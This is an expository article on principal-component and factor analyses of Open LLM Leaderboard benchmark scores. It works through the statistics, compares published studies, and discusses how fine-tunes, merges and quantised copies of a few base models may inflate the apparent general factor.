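# Principal-component analyses of open leaderboard scores for language models

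## The leaderboard and what its first principal component measures

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers usually compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of open models, whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran it from 2023 to early 2025 and scored thousands of models on the same few benchmarks. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and researchers from several fields have applied principal component analysis to it. This method finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the rows, called the first principal component. On this table, it usually accounts for most of the differences between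 models. Some researchers interpret it as a general ability, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists extract from human test scores. Others suspect that it tracks model size, or that it partly reflects which models are on the leaderboard, since a great many were built from the same few earlier models.

### How the leaderboard worked

*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (Hugging Face, June 2024) traces the leaderboard to a team at the company that had tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible. Developers gave no reproducible code and often used the prompts and settings that suited their own models best. The team therefore tested every model with the same set-up and the same questions in the same order. It used the Evaluation Harness, a free test suite from the research group EleutherAI, and Hugging Face froze it at one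 version so that early and late scores would stay comparable.

In both versions of the leaderboard, anyone could add a model to the queue. Hugging Face ran the models on spare hours of its own computing cluster, and a program marked the answers. In version 1, models ran in the order they were submitted. Users sometimes submitted many variants of a model at once, and for version 2 the company let the community vote on which models to run first.

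Each version had six benchmarks. Version 1 started with the first four in the table below, and Hugging Face added WinoGrande and GSM8K later. The details for version 1 come from Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, and those for version 2 come from its *Leaderboards documentation*. The last column gives the number of worked examples in the prompt before each question.

| Version | Benchmark | Content | Examples |
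|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC | Grade-school science questions | 25 |
| 1 | HellaSwag | Commonsense inference, on which people score about 95% | 10 |
| 1 | MMLU | Questions from 57 fields, among them law, history and elementary mathematics | 5 |
| 1 | TruthfulQA | Tendency to repeat falsehoods common online | 0 (but six question-and-answer pairs precede every question) |
| 1 | WinoGrande | Harder commonsense puzzles | 5 |
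| 1 | GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | 5 |
| 2 | IFEval | Explicit instructions that a program can check, such as using a given keyword | 0 |
| 2 | BBH | 23 hard tasks in arithmetic, logic, language and world knowledge | 3 |
| 2 | MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from high-school competitions | 4 |
| 2 | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, four choices each | 0 |
| 2 | MuSR | Murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words | 0 |
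| 2 | MMLU-Pro | A cleaned and harder MMLU, with ten choices in place of four | 5 |

Hugging Face replaced the whole set of benchmarks in June 2024 for three reasons. First, models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so those benchmarks no longer separated the best models. Second, some newer models showed signs of having trained on benchmark questions or very similar ones. Hugging Face singled out GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which had been included in some fine-tuning datasets. Third, some scores were wrong. MMLU contained incorrect answers, and the scoring of GSM8K treated a colon as the end of a reply, which lowered the scores of models that gave wordy answers. Several models, mostly from the Chinese developer 01-ai, had scored zero on GSM8K for that reason but then did fairly well on MATH Level 5.

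A principal component analysis treats a zero caused by a stray colon the same as one caused by an inability to add. Formatting also affected scores in version 2. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions in February 2025 after it found that its program had rejected some correct MATH answers over their formatting. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Two researchers who downloaded the table a few months apart may therefore have analysed different mathematics scores under the same column name.

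By mid-March 2025, a post by the user burtenshaw on Hugging Face's site had called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead", and the company's evaluation team now lists it among its archived projects on Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. The team puts the total at over 11,000 models since 2023, of which the version 2 results table holds about 4,580 rows. The results tables for both versions remain online, but they are no longer updated, so the analyses cover no models released after early 2025.

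### What counts as a model

Each entry on the board is one submitted model with its row of scores, and the models are made in very different ways. A base model is trained from scratch on general text. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on a smaller dataset, such as conversations to turn it into a chat assistant. A merge combines the weights of two or more existing models, usually without further training. A quantised copy holds the same weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model smaller and faster but can reduce its accuracy.

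All four kinds appeared in the ranking as separate rows. A post on the Hugging Face profile page of Clémentine Fourrier, who maintained the board, gives an average score of 70.08 for a copy of Cohere's Command R+ quantised to four bits. Hugging Face described some high-ranking models as the product of more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging. In the introduction to its documentation, the company also warns that merged models tend to score higher than their actual performance warrants.

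Related models can score differently. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the chat version of a base model from Meta, scored 4.92 on GPQA, while the base model scored 19.67. IFEval tends to favour chat models, since base models have not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning can therefore raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others. But a lightly fine-tuned or quantised copy will often score very close to the original on every benchmark, and the ranking does not distinguish such copies from independent models. Hugging Face's results table for version 2 does have columns for the base model and for whether an entry is a merge, and analysts can sort by them.

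### Principal component analysis, step by step

The procedure is short enough to carry out on a small invented table of five models and three benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Common sense | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | 44 |
| B | 20 | 74 | 52 |
| C | 40 | 72 | 48 |
| D | 50 | 78 | 46 |
| E | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| *Mean* | *40* | *74* | *50* |

The analyst first centres the scores by subtracting each column's mean. Model A's scores become (−30, −4, −6) and model E's become (40, 2, 10). This removes the effect of each benchmark's average difficulty and leaves only the differences between models.

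The analyst then computes the covariance matrix. For each pair of columns, the analyst multiplies each model's two centred scores, adds up the products, and divides by the number of models minus one, which is four here. Pairing a column with itself gives its variance, which for mathematics is (900 + 400 + 0 + 100 + 1,600) / 4 = 750.

| | Mathematics | Common sense | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
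| Mathematics | 750 | 60 | 125 |
| Common sense | 60 | 10 | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 125 | 8 | 40 |

The variances on the diagonal add up to 800, the total variance of the table. The first principal component, or PC1, is the weighted sum of the three columns that has the greatest variance when the squares of the weights must add up to one. (Without this restriction, larger weights would always give a larger variance.) Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The second eigenvalue is the greatest variance such a weighted sum can have when its weights must be at right angles to the first set, and the third is the variance when the weights must be at right angles to both earlier sets. The eigenvalues, here 776.1, 19.0 and 4.9, always add up to the total variance.

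The last step is to divide the largest eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which gives a PC1 share of 776.1 / 800, or 97%.

PC1 is essentially the mathematics score, so that result is weak evidence for a single dimension. Its weights are 0.98 for mathematics, 0.08 for common sense and 0.17 for truthfulness. Mathematics accounts for 750 of the 800 units of variance because its scores run from 10 to 80, while those for common sense run from 70 to 78. PC1 therefore mostly reflects the column with the widest spread.

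Standardising removes this effect. The analyst divides each centred column by its standard deviation (27.4, 3.2 and 6.3 here), so every benchmark has a variance of one. The covariance matrix is then the correlation matrix, with correlations of 0.69 between mathematics and common sense, 0.72 between mathematics and truthfulness, and 0.40 between common sense and truthfulness. Its eigenvalues are 2.22, 0.60 and 0.18, which sum to three, the number of benchmarks. PC1's share of the variance falls to 74%, and its weights become more even, at 0.63, 0.54 and 0.55.

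Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The one from raw scores would be the right choice if a point meant the same on every benchmark, but on the leaderboard it does not. In the version 1 table on Hugging Face, GSM8K scores run from 0 to 88.2 and WinoGrande scores from 47.2 to 91.5. In a copy of the version 2 table on Hugging Face, IFEval scores run from 0 to 90 and GPQA scores only from 0 to 29.4. If the scores in two columns have distributions of the same shape but one has three times the range, it has nine times the variance.

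Version 2's table lists each score twice, raw and normalised. To make the average fairer, Hugging Face rescaled every benchmark so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. On a two-choice test, a raw score of 50 becomes 0. This rescaling multiplies the variance of a two-choice test by four and that of a four-choice test by about 1.8, but doesn't change the variance of a test without answer choices, such as MATH. An analysis of unstandardised scores will therefore give the first component one share of the variance with the raw columns and another with the normalised ones. Correlations barely change, because linear rescaling preserves them. They can shift only because scores below chance become zero and because some benchmarks average several separately normalised subtasks. This is a good practical reason to prefer standardised scores for this board, and a published share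 is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of score the analysis used.

### From correlations to a share

With standardised scores the PC1 share depends only on the correlations and on the number of benchmarks. There is a case simple enough to solve outright. Suppose that *p* tests all correlate equally with one another, at some positive *r*. Give each test the same weight, 1/√*p*, so that the squares add up to one. The variance of the weighted sum is then the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix, divided by *p*. Those entries are *p* ones on the diagonal and *p*(*p* − 1) copies of *r* elsewhere, which gives 1 + (*p* − 1)*r*. When *r* is positive no other set of weights does better, so this is the largest eigenvalue. (The other *p* − 1 eigenvalues are all equal to 1 − *r*.) The total variance is *p*, and hence

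PC1 share = (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

For six benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the share is (1 + 5 × 0.7) / 6 = 4.5 / 6, or 75%.

The formula converts between the share of variance the first component explains and the correlation among the benchmarks. Saying that one component explains 75% of the variance across six benchmarks conveys roughly the same information as saying that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.7, though it sounds more like a discovery about the structure of machine ability. The conversion for six benchmarks is as follows.

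| Correlation between every pair | PC1 share, six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 92% |

The first component's share of the variance cannot fall to zero. Six uncorrelated benchmarks still give 17%, because each of the six components then explains an equal share. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 85% for two benchmarks, 77.5% for four and 75% for six, and it approaches 70% as more are added. A figure from the first four benchmarks of version 1 is therefore slightly higher than one from all six would be at the same level of correlation.

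Real correlations differ from one another, so using their average for *r* in the formula gives a lower bound on the true share. The bound is close when the correlations are fairly similar. In the invented table, the average correlation is 0.60, which gives a bound of 73.7%, and the actual share is 74.0%. The gap can be much larger when the correlations vary widely or some are negative. This may be true of Version 2, because Hugging Face said at its launch that the new benchmarks did not always correlate with one another, though MMLU-Pro and BBH correlated rather well.

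### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

Researchers have used factor models as well as principal component analysis on this leaderboard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Kearns, 2025), describes two parallel traditions. Computer scientists tend to compute principal components, whereas social scientists fit factor models, which come from the study of human intelligence. Both methods give a percentage for a general component or factor, but they define that percentage differently, so the same scores will produce different values.

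A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores. It contains whatever is in them, including the noise of each benchmark and the skills that only that benchmark requires. A factor model starts from the other end. It assumes an unobserved variable, the factor, that influences the scores, and it allows each test a residual for measurement error and anything else the tests do not share. In the version with one factor, a standardised score is

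score = loading × general factor + residual

and the squared loading is the fraction of that test's variance that the model credits to the factor. Two tests can then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If every correlation is *r*, every squared loading must be *r* as well. With six tests correlated at 0.7 the factor gets 70% of the variance where PC1 gets 75%. The difference is (1 − *r*)/*p*, the slice of test-specific variance that the component sweeps up. For unrelated tests the contrast is starker: the factor gets nothing at all, and PC1 still gets its 17%.

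A bifactor model divides the credit further. It gives each test a general factor and at most one narrower factor, uncorrelated with the general one, for what a group of tests share among themselves:

score = loading₁ × general factor + loading₂ × narrower factor + residual

A one-factor model has no separate factor for the extra correlation between two mathematics tests, so that correlation tends to inflate the general loadings. The bifactor model can assign it to a mathematics factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of model to results from more than 4,000 entries on the leaderboard. Each "test" in their equations is a single question that a language model gets right or wrong, and each of the six narrower factors belongs to a benchmark. This makes their figures even less comparable to a PC1 share computed on six benchmark averages, where chance variation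 on single questions has largely averaged out.

An invented example shows the size of the gaps. Six standardised tests form three pairs, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.6 between tests from different pairs. Suppose the two tests in each pair depend equally on their narrower factor. The same correlation matrix then yields all of the following.

| Quantity | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
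| PC1 share | (1 + 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) / 6 | 70% |
| One common factor, share of total variance | average of the 15 correlations | 64% |
| General factor of a bifactor model, share of total variance | correlation between pairs | 60% |
| The same general factor, share of common variance | 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) | 75% |

Papers often report the percentage in the last row without much comment. It is a share of common variance, which is what remains after removing the residuals and makes up 80% of the total in the example. The general factor looks more dominant here than in the row above because the base is smaller. These percentages are comparable only within one row. A paper that reports 75% on this definition and another that reports 70% for PC1 could be describing the same data, and a reader who ranked them would wrongly conclude that the first had stronger evidence for a general factor.

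Before they interpret a component, researchers also want to know whether it is larger than chance would produce. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables of the same size as the real one, with unrelated columns, and compute the eigenvalues of each. They treat a component as real only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average, or more strictly the 95th percentile, of the eigenvalues of the same rank across the random tables.

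PC1 will easily pass this test on a table with thousands of rows and six correlated columns. With so many rows, random columns have correlations near zero and eigenvalues all close to one, whereas correlations of 0.7 give a first eigenvalue of 4.5. Passing therefore shows that the benchmarks correlate in this table, which is not in dispute, but not why they correlate.

### What a large share could be a fact about

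PC1 may reflect model size. Models with more parameters (the network's individual weights) tend to do better on nearly everything, so scores will be correlated for that reason alone on a list that runs from small models to very large ones. Kearns argues that the dominant factor on this leaderboard appears to be a proxy for model scale, and that principal components have the same defect. If he is right, PC1 is still a real regularity among language models, but "general ability" is a misleading name for something that can mostly be read off the parameter count. People who agree on the share of variance PC1 explains can still disagree about what it means.

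The other candidate is the sample of models. The PC1 share correctly summarises any table of scores, but using it to describe language models in general treats the rows as separate cases of what a language model can be. Hardy and colleagues object that many entries are fine-tunes, merges or quantised copies of a small number of base models, so counting them as independent is pseudo-replication. In their view, this makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the apparent structure towards the families with the most members. Fifty lightly altered copies of one model contribute fifty rows to every correlation on the board, though they may hold little more information than a single row. Parallel analysis does not correct for this, because its random tables have independent rows.

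A large share of variance on the first component may describe language models in general or only this collection of them. If it describes models in general, it should stay roughly the same when someone removes the near-duplicates or replaces the open list with models from separate developers. Otherwise, removing the related models should change it. The share could then rise or fall, because extra copies can either increase the differences along the first component or fill the table with models that hardly differ on it.

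## Analyses that use every entry

In October 2023, David Ilić ran a factor analysis on all 1,232 models then in the leaderboard's results. His sample therefore includes whatever fine-tunes, merges and copies users had submitted by then. He wanted to know whether language models have a general factor like the one in human test scores, which psychologists call *g*.

Version 1 still had only its first four benchmarks when Ilić analysed it, which is very few columns for a factor analysis. But MMLU consists of 57 subject tests, which make 60 subtests with ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. Ilić dropped the subtests on which too many models scored near chance and kept about 22. This is reasonable, because a model that knows nothing scores about 25% on a four-choice test, and differences among models that are all guessing are due to luck. But dropping these subtests also removes low correlations, which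 tends to raise the first component's share of the variance. His result describes the 22 or so subtests that separated the models of 2023 and may not hold for all 60.

The remaining subtests correlated with one another at 0.84 on average. The first unrotated factor, meaning the first factor before variance is redistributed among factors, accounted for 85.4% of the total variance. This is close to the share expected if all 22 tests correlated equally at 0.84, in which case the first principal component would account for (1 + 21 × 0.84) / 22, or 84.7%, and a single common factor would account for 84%.

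Most subtests had very high loadings on the factor, with an average of 0.92. TruthfulQA had the lowest, at 0.57, so the factor accounts for only about a third of the differences in models' scores on it. This may be partly because some fine-tuning datasets included TruthfulQA questions, and training on them can raise a model's TruthfulQA score without improving its score on chemistry questions.

Parallel analysis suggested two factors. Ilić kept one, which he thought accounted for the observed variance, but he left open that later studies might find a hierarchy of factors. In random tables with 1,232 rows and 22 columns, the second eigenvalue is only about 1.2, so parallel analysis can retain a second factor that explains only 5 or 6% of the variance. Such a factor could be real but matter little next to a first factor that explains 85%.

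Ilić also found that the factor correlated at 0.48 with model size, which means size explains only about 23% of the variance in the factor. This counts somewhat against Kearns's view that the dominant factor is a proxy for scale, but doesn't refute it, because scale also includes the amount of training text, which the parameter count leaves out, and a linear correlation understates any relationship with diminishing returns.

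For comparison, Ilić put the general factor's share in people at about 40%. He wondered whether the gap arose because no model had been trained disproportionately on one ability. The choice of tests could also explain it. Psychologists design human test batteries to cover different abilities, such as vocabulary, memory and spatial reasoning. Only three of Ilić's original 60 subtests came from outside MMLU, so at least 19 of the final 22 must be multiple-choice exams from that benchmark.

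### What the reliability test can detect

To check whether the factor depended on particular subtests, Ilić randomly divided them into two sets, extracted a factor from each, and compared each model's two scores. Across 100 random splits, the scores correlated at 0.99.

That is impressive agreement, but it follows almost entirely from the average correlation. If *m* tests in one set and *m* in the other all correlate at *r*, the totals of the two sets correlate at

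*mr* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With 11 subtests on each side and a correlation of 0.84, this comes to 9.24 / 9.4, or 0.98. Any 22 tests that correlate this highly will pass.

The splits also have nothing to do with the sample of models, because every one of them uses the same 1,232 rows. If someone pasted nine more copies of each row into the table, all 100 correlations would stay exactly as they were. A check on the sample would have to do the opposite, which is to keep the subtests fixed and change the models. Even then, random halves of the models would not be enough, since each half would contain fine-tunes of the same base models as the other. It would be better to leave out a whole family at a time. (A follow-up study of 2024 did remove similar models before the analysis.)

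Ilić also analyzed a second sample, from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older collection of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The general factor again accounted for 85% of the variance. The sample had only 88 entries, which he acknowledged barely met the minimum for a factor analysis.

The replication carries less weight because the GLUE entries are probably not independent of one another. Many teams built their GLUE systems on BERT, a network that Google released in 2018, or on close successors to it, so the two leaderboards may have the same weakness. The GLUE result shows that a dominant factor isn't peculiar to MMLU or to the chat models of 2023, but it doesn't establish that the factor would survive in a sample of unrelated models.

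### Six benchmarks and 739 questions

In July 2024, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues published a larger analysis, *metabench*. They mainly wanted to make the leaderboard cheaper to run, and found the general factor at the end of that work. They collected about 152 million answers from individual models to 28,632 questions across all six version 1 benchmarks.

This analysis excluded merges and flagged models but kept fine-tunes, so it does not quite cover the whole leaderboard. The filter left 6,875 models from 1,355 users, and 5,055 of these models had data for all six benchmarks.

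They then cut down the questions in four steps:

1. They removed questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly, questions on which the models hardly differed, and questions almost unrelated to the total score on their benchmark. About 22,000 remained. HellaSwag alone lost 2,729 questions for being too easy.
2. For each benchmark, they drew 10,000 random sets of 350 questions and kept a set that predicted the full score well.
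3. They fitted item response models to these sets. In such a model, the probability of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Each question has a difficulty, which sets where the curve rises, and a loading, which sets how steeply. A steep question is very informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty and says little about the rest.
4. They divided the range of ability into bands and picked the most informative question for each band.

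This left 739 questions, less than 3% of the original number. With them, Kipnis and colleagues could reconstruct the score on each benchmark with an average root mean square error of 1.5 percentage points, and the mean of the six scores with an error of 0.8 points. The final version of *metabench* reduces these errors to 1.24 and 0.58.

Part of this accuracy comes from overlap between benchmarks. The average error was 1.9 points when the team predicted each benchmark only from its own selected questions, and 1.5 points when they used the ability estimates from all six benchmarks. Careful selection reduced the error only modestly. The best random set of 739 questions estimated the mean score with an error of 0.92 points, compared with 0.81 for the chosen set. Many of the 28,632 questions therefore seem to provide the same information about these models.

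Kipnis and colleagues measured the errors on models they had set aside at random after sorting by score, so a fine-tune in the test set could easily share a base model with others in the training set. They argue that new submissions will probably resemble the old ones, so the short test should still work. That is a reasonable defence of a tool for this leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the test would work for a new kind of model.

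Correlations between the six benchmark scores ranged from 0.57, for MMLU and TruthfulQA, to 0.96, for ARC and WinoGrande. One common factor accounted for 79.3% of the variance in both the original scores and the ability estimates from the reduced set of questions. In a principal component analysis of the correlations that Kipnis and colleagues published, PC1 accounts for 82% of the variance.

However, one factor does not describe these scores very well. The root mean square error of approximation, a standard measure of misfit, is 0.31 for the original scores, where researchers usually want less than about 0.08. ARC's loading is 1.001, so the factor would have to explain slightly more than all of ARC's variance, which is impossible. A second factor raises the variance explained to 83.6% and consists almost entirely of TruthfulQA. With the ability estimates, the second factor instead separates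 MMLU and GSM8K from the other benchmarks. Kipnis and colleagues preferred the one-factor model, and the second factor would be hard to build a theory on because it changes with the scoring method. Still, the misfit means that the benchmarks share something beyond the one factor, which can be hidden when that factor explains a high share of the variance.

The team acknowledged that most users had submitted several models and that many models were fine-tunes of others, so treating them as separate test-takers could in the extreme case amount to testing "several batches of clones". As a check, the team kept only the last model from each user and compared the distribution of scores on every benchmark with that in the full sample. The distributions were very similar, although high scores were somewhat more common in the full sample.

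This is weak evidence about the general factor, because the factor depends on correlations between benchmarks, which can change even if the distribution for each benchmark stays the same. Taking one model per user also does not remove all related models, since different users can fine-tune the same base model. The paper leaves to future work the question of how much similar architectures and fine-tuning affect the results.

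### Redundant tests

Related models in the rows of the table can give the first component a large share of the variance. Near-identical tests in the columns can have the same effect, whatever models are in the table.

If four tests all correlate at 0.6, the formula gives a PC1 share of (1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4, or 70%. If one of them is replaced with 19 tests that correlate at 0.9 with one another and still at 0.6 with the other three, the share rises to 84%. It rises because 19 of the 22 columns now measure much the same thing, even though the models haven't changed and the other three tests are as distinct from the rest as before. Those 19 columns account for 93% of the first component's squared weight. Ilić's table has the same structure, with MMLU subjects as the large block.

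Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, analysed an even more uniform table, which covers 5,452 models from version 1 of the leaderboard and has only MMLU subjects as columns. Two principal components explain 90% of the variance. Smola wanted to run a new model on a few tests and predict its scores on the others. He measured success by R², the fraction of the variance in the remaining scores that the predictions explain, for models left out of the fitting.

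Scores on one well-chosen subject predict scores on the other 56 with an R² of 0.86, and using five well-chosen subjects raises it to 0.92. Five subjects picked at random reach 0.89. In *You don't need all the benchmarks*, a blog post on the same data, Smola remarks that one could almost choose at random.

These results also place the first component's share between about 86% and 90%. It must be at least about 86% because no single column can explain more of a standardised table than PC1 does. It must be below 90% because Smola needed more than one component to reach that level. A single subject chosen at random predicts the others with an average R² of 0.75, which corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.87. For that correlation, the equal-correlation formula gives a share of 87%.

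A share of 87% across 57 parts of one exam is much less surprising than the same figure across unrelated tasks. The subjects use the same format and kind of prompt, so a model that handles multiple choice badly will lose marks in both law and physics. Hardy and colleagues found a similar problem with individual questions on the leaderboard. Some show local dependence, meaning that they remain correlated after the statistical model has accounted for the factors they share.

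The weight of MMLU may have added only a few points to Ilić's 85%, since PC1 explains 82% of the variance in metabench's six benchmark averages, only one of which is MMLU. But the two studies used different samples, and some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so chance alone can give their scores a standard error of up to five percentage points. This noise lowers the correlations between subjects, while an average over thousands of questions has almost no such error. In a table of subjects, redundancy therefore raises the PC1 share and noise lowers it, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

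Smola's prediction method treats each model's row as an independent draw from a normal distribution. He calls this assumption obviously wrong because of the shape of the scores and the missing values, but he does not mention that models may be related. He also reports that the results are stable when he fits the correlations on only a tenth of the models, about 545. This stability doesn't help determine whether most rows repeat information in others, because 545 unrelated models would also be plenty for estimating two strong components.

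Smola's paper includes a more relevant check. He left out each family of related models in turn and predicted its scores from the others. The two selection methods that had done best on MMLU remained the best, but predictions were usually less accurate for a family left out of the fitting. So some of what the correlations capture carries over to unfamiliar families, but random train-test splits overstate how accurate the predictions would be for a new family. The check tests only prediction, so it doesn't show what the PC1 share would be without the related models.

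### Version 2, and the effect of the range of models

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, covers all 4,576 entries in the version 2 table. He gives an effective dimensionality in place of a PC1 share. It is

*k*² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

where *k* is the number of benchmarks and the λs are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. The result is 1 if the first component accounts for everything and *k* if all components are equal.

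Wang obtains a participation ratio of 1.78 for the full table of six benchmarks. The eigenvalues add up to six, so their squares must add up to 36 / 1.78, or 20.2. The first component therefore has between 68% of the variance, if the rest all lies along one other component, and 74%, if the rest is split equally among the other five. This share is clearly lower than on version 1, which fits Hugging Face's remark that the new benchmarks did not always correlate with one another.

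Wang also combined the benchmarks from both versions into one table of 12 benchmarks and 295 models. Its effective dimensionality is 2.11, so the PC1 share can be at most 68%. Smola's table has nearly five times as many columns but a much higher PC1 share, so the share depends on how different the tests are, not only on how many there are.

The choice of models matters at least as much. In the top 10% of the version 2 table, the effective dimensionality rises to 3.94, and the first component can explain at most 44% of the variance. Wang interprets the full table as dominated by a general factor that runs from small models to large ones, with other dimensions becoming visible among the best models. But some of the drop in the first component's share comes directly from the selection. That component is close to an average of the scores, so keeping only the models with the highest averages removes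 most of the variation along it, and would do so even if a real general ability existed. A large share on the full table is therefore due in good part to very weak models, and is much less informative about how the leading models differ.

Wang's main results use a smaller version 2 table of 458 models, which has an effective dimensionality of 1.88 (95% interval 1.77 to 2.02). He bootstrapped the interval by repeatedly resampling the table's rows and recalculating the dimensionality. If he resampled rows individually, as the ordinary bootstrap does, the interval is probably too narrow for a table with many related models.

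The table below collects the results. Shares marked with an asterisk are calculated from published correlations, prediction results or effective dimensionalities.

| Study | Date | Entries | Tests | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | October 2023 | 1,232 | About 22 subtests, mostly from MMLU | First unrotated factor | 85.4% |
| Ilić | October 2023 | 88 (GLUE) | GLUE tasks | General factor | 85% |
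| Kipnis and colleagues | July 2024 | 4,170 with all six scores, no merges | Six version 1 benchmarks | One common factor | 79.3% |
| Kipnis and colleagues | July 2024 | The same 4,170 | Six version 1 benchmarks | PC1 | 82%* |
| Smola | 2026 | 5,452 | 57 MMLU subjects | PC1 | About 87%* |
| Wang | 2026 | 4,576 | Six version 2 benchmarks | PC1 | 68–74%* |
| Wang | 2026 | 295 | 12 benchmarks from both versions | PC1 | At most 68%* |

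## How many entries are fine-tunes, merges or copies

Ilić, Smola and Wang gave every entry one row, whatever its origin. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, traced 3,360 of the 4,576 entries in the version 2 table, or 73%, to a known base model. They did this to separate the effects of fine-tuning from what a model had gained in its original training.

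### Tracing entries to a base model

Jin and colleagues found that the model in the "Base Model" column of Hugging Face's results table is usually itself a fine-tune of something like Llama-3-8B. If one user fine-tunes a base, a second fine-tunes the result and a third does the same again, the three entries will have different names in the column, though they belong to one family. Sorting by this column would therefore split large families into many small ones. Some entries for merges even list the merge itself as the base model. In one copy of the table on Hugging Face, the base model of Mistral-Small-Gutenberg-Doppel-22B is given as Mistral-Small-Gutenberg-Doppel-22B, followed by the word "Merge" in brackets.

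Another column, "Generation", appears to count the recorded steps of descent. Its values range from 0 to 10 in a copy of the table on Hugging Face.

Jin and colleagues worked around the column with a program that tried several kinds of evidence, the most reliable first:

1. It searched the entry's name for an explicit base and size, such as "Llama-3.1-8B".
2. If it found none, it looked for a looser clue in the name, such as "mistral" or "qwen2.5", and used the number of parameters to settle the size where necessary.
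3. If the name was no use, it compared the network's architecture and number of parameters with those of known bases.

The third step was strict for Llama, because many developers use Meta's architecture without its weights. To count as a relative of Llama-3-8B at this step, a model had to have between 7.8 and 8.3 billion parameters. The program allowed wider ranges for architectures such as Mistral and Qwen, because models that use those architectures usually use the weights too. This step is needed for entries such as Hyena-12b, which has Mistral's architecture but a name that gives no hint of its origin.

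The program left the base blank where the evidence was weak, so the 1,216 entries without a base are not all independent models. Many may be fine-tunes with uninformative names, or members of families that the program did not cover. There could also be errors among the 3,360 entries with a base, since users name their own models. Those entries also include the base models themselves, though each base normally takes up only a row or two.

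| Group | Entries | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| All entries in version 2 | 4,576 | 100% |
| Traced to a base model | 3,360 | 73% |
| Not traced | 1,216 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, all sizes | 796 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B alone | 332 | 7% |

The eight most used bases were Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 7B and 14B) from Alibaba, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI, and Gemma-2-9B from Google. All are small enough for a hobbyist to fine-tune on rented hardware, which is probably why they are so common. Qwen2.5 comes in several sizes, so its 796 entries belong to several families. The 332 entries from Qwen2.5-14B are a single family and make up one row in fourteen.

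Counts by submitter and by architecture show a similar concentration. Hardy and colleagues found that 714 accounts had submitted the 4,281 entries they studied, an average of six each. At their coarsest level of grouping, the entries have only 54 architectures, or about 79 entries per architecture. Unrelated models can share an architecture, so these groups are broader than families as defined here, and 54 is not the number of independent models.

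### The leaderboard's own labels

Hugging Face's *FAQ* describes five types of entry. Pretrained models are base models, and continuously pretrained models are base models that someone has trained further, often on more specialised text. The other three types are models fine-tuned on a particular dataset, chat models, and "merges and moerges". A moerge combines several existing models into a mixture of experts, a network in which a small component called a router sends each piece of text to only some of the experts. Hardy and colleagues found seven types in the data, so the FAQ's list is incomplete.

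One model can also legitimately have several rows. Users could submit it at different precisions, such as 16 bits and 4 bits, or submit a later revision of the same files. Visitors need both the 16-bit and 4-bit rows to see how quantisation affects its scores. Hugging Face asked users to report duplicates only if both the precision and the revision were identical.

Visitors could filter out some fine-tunes, merges and copies by restricting the leaderboard to a set of trusted developers, such as EleutherAI, Cohere and Mistral AI, or by hiding merges and flagged models. Flagging was a way to report entries with unfair scores, including models trained on the test questions and unattributed copies of other models.

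These labels are not reliable enough for an exact count by type. In *Incorrect hide filters on some models* (August 2024), CoolSpring reported that quite a few entries had the type "merge" but another field marking them as not merged, while others had the reverse. Two of CoolSpring's own models were among them, although CoolSpring had submitted both as merges. Both also lacked a licence, so the leaderboard treated them as incomplete and listed them as unavailable. After CoolSpring added licences, the merge filter hid both correctly. Removing merges by one field will therefore give a somewhat different sample from removing them by the other.

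### How a merge is made, and why its descent is hard to trace

Fine-tunes of the same base have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so a user can simply average them, weight by weight. Let *W* stand for the weights of the base, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the changes that three separate rounds of fine-tuning made to them. The three fine-tunes are then *W* + *a*, *W* + *b* and *W* + *c*, and an equal merge of the first two is

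*W* + (*a* + *b*) / 2

Merging fine-tunes of the same base model dilutes the changes made by each fine-tune but keeps the base at full strength, however many times users repeat the process. People can therefore often tell which family a merge belongs to even if nobody knows its parents. Averaging models from different bases seldom works, because two networks trained separately store similar skills in different places.

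Some users merge models by interpolating along an arc rather than a straight line, and others stack layers from two models to make a deeper one. A stacked model has more parameters than either parent, so a program that matches on parameter counts can miss it.

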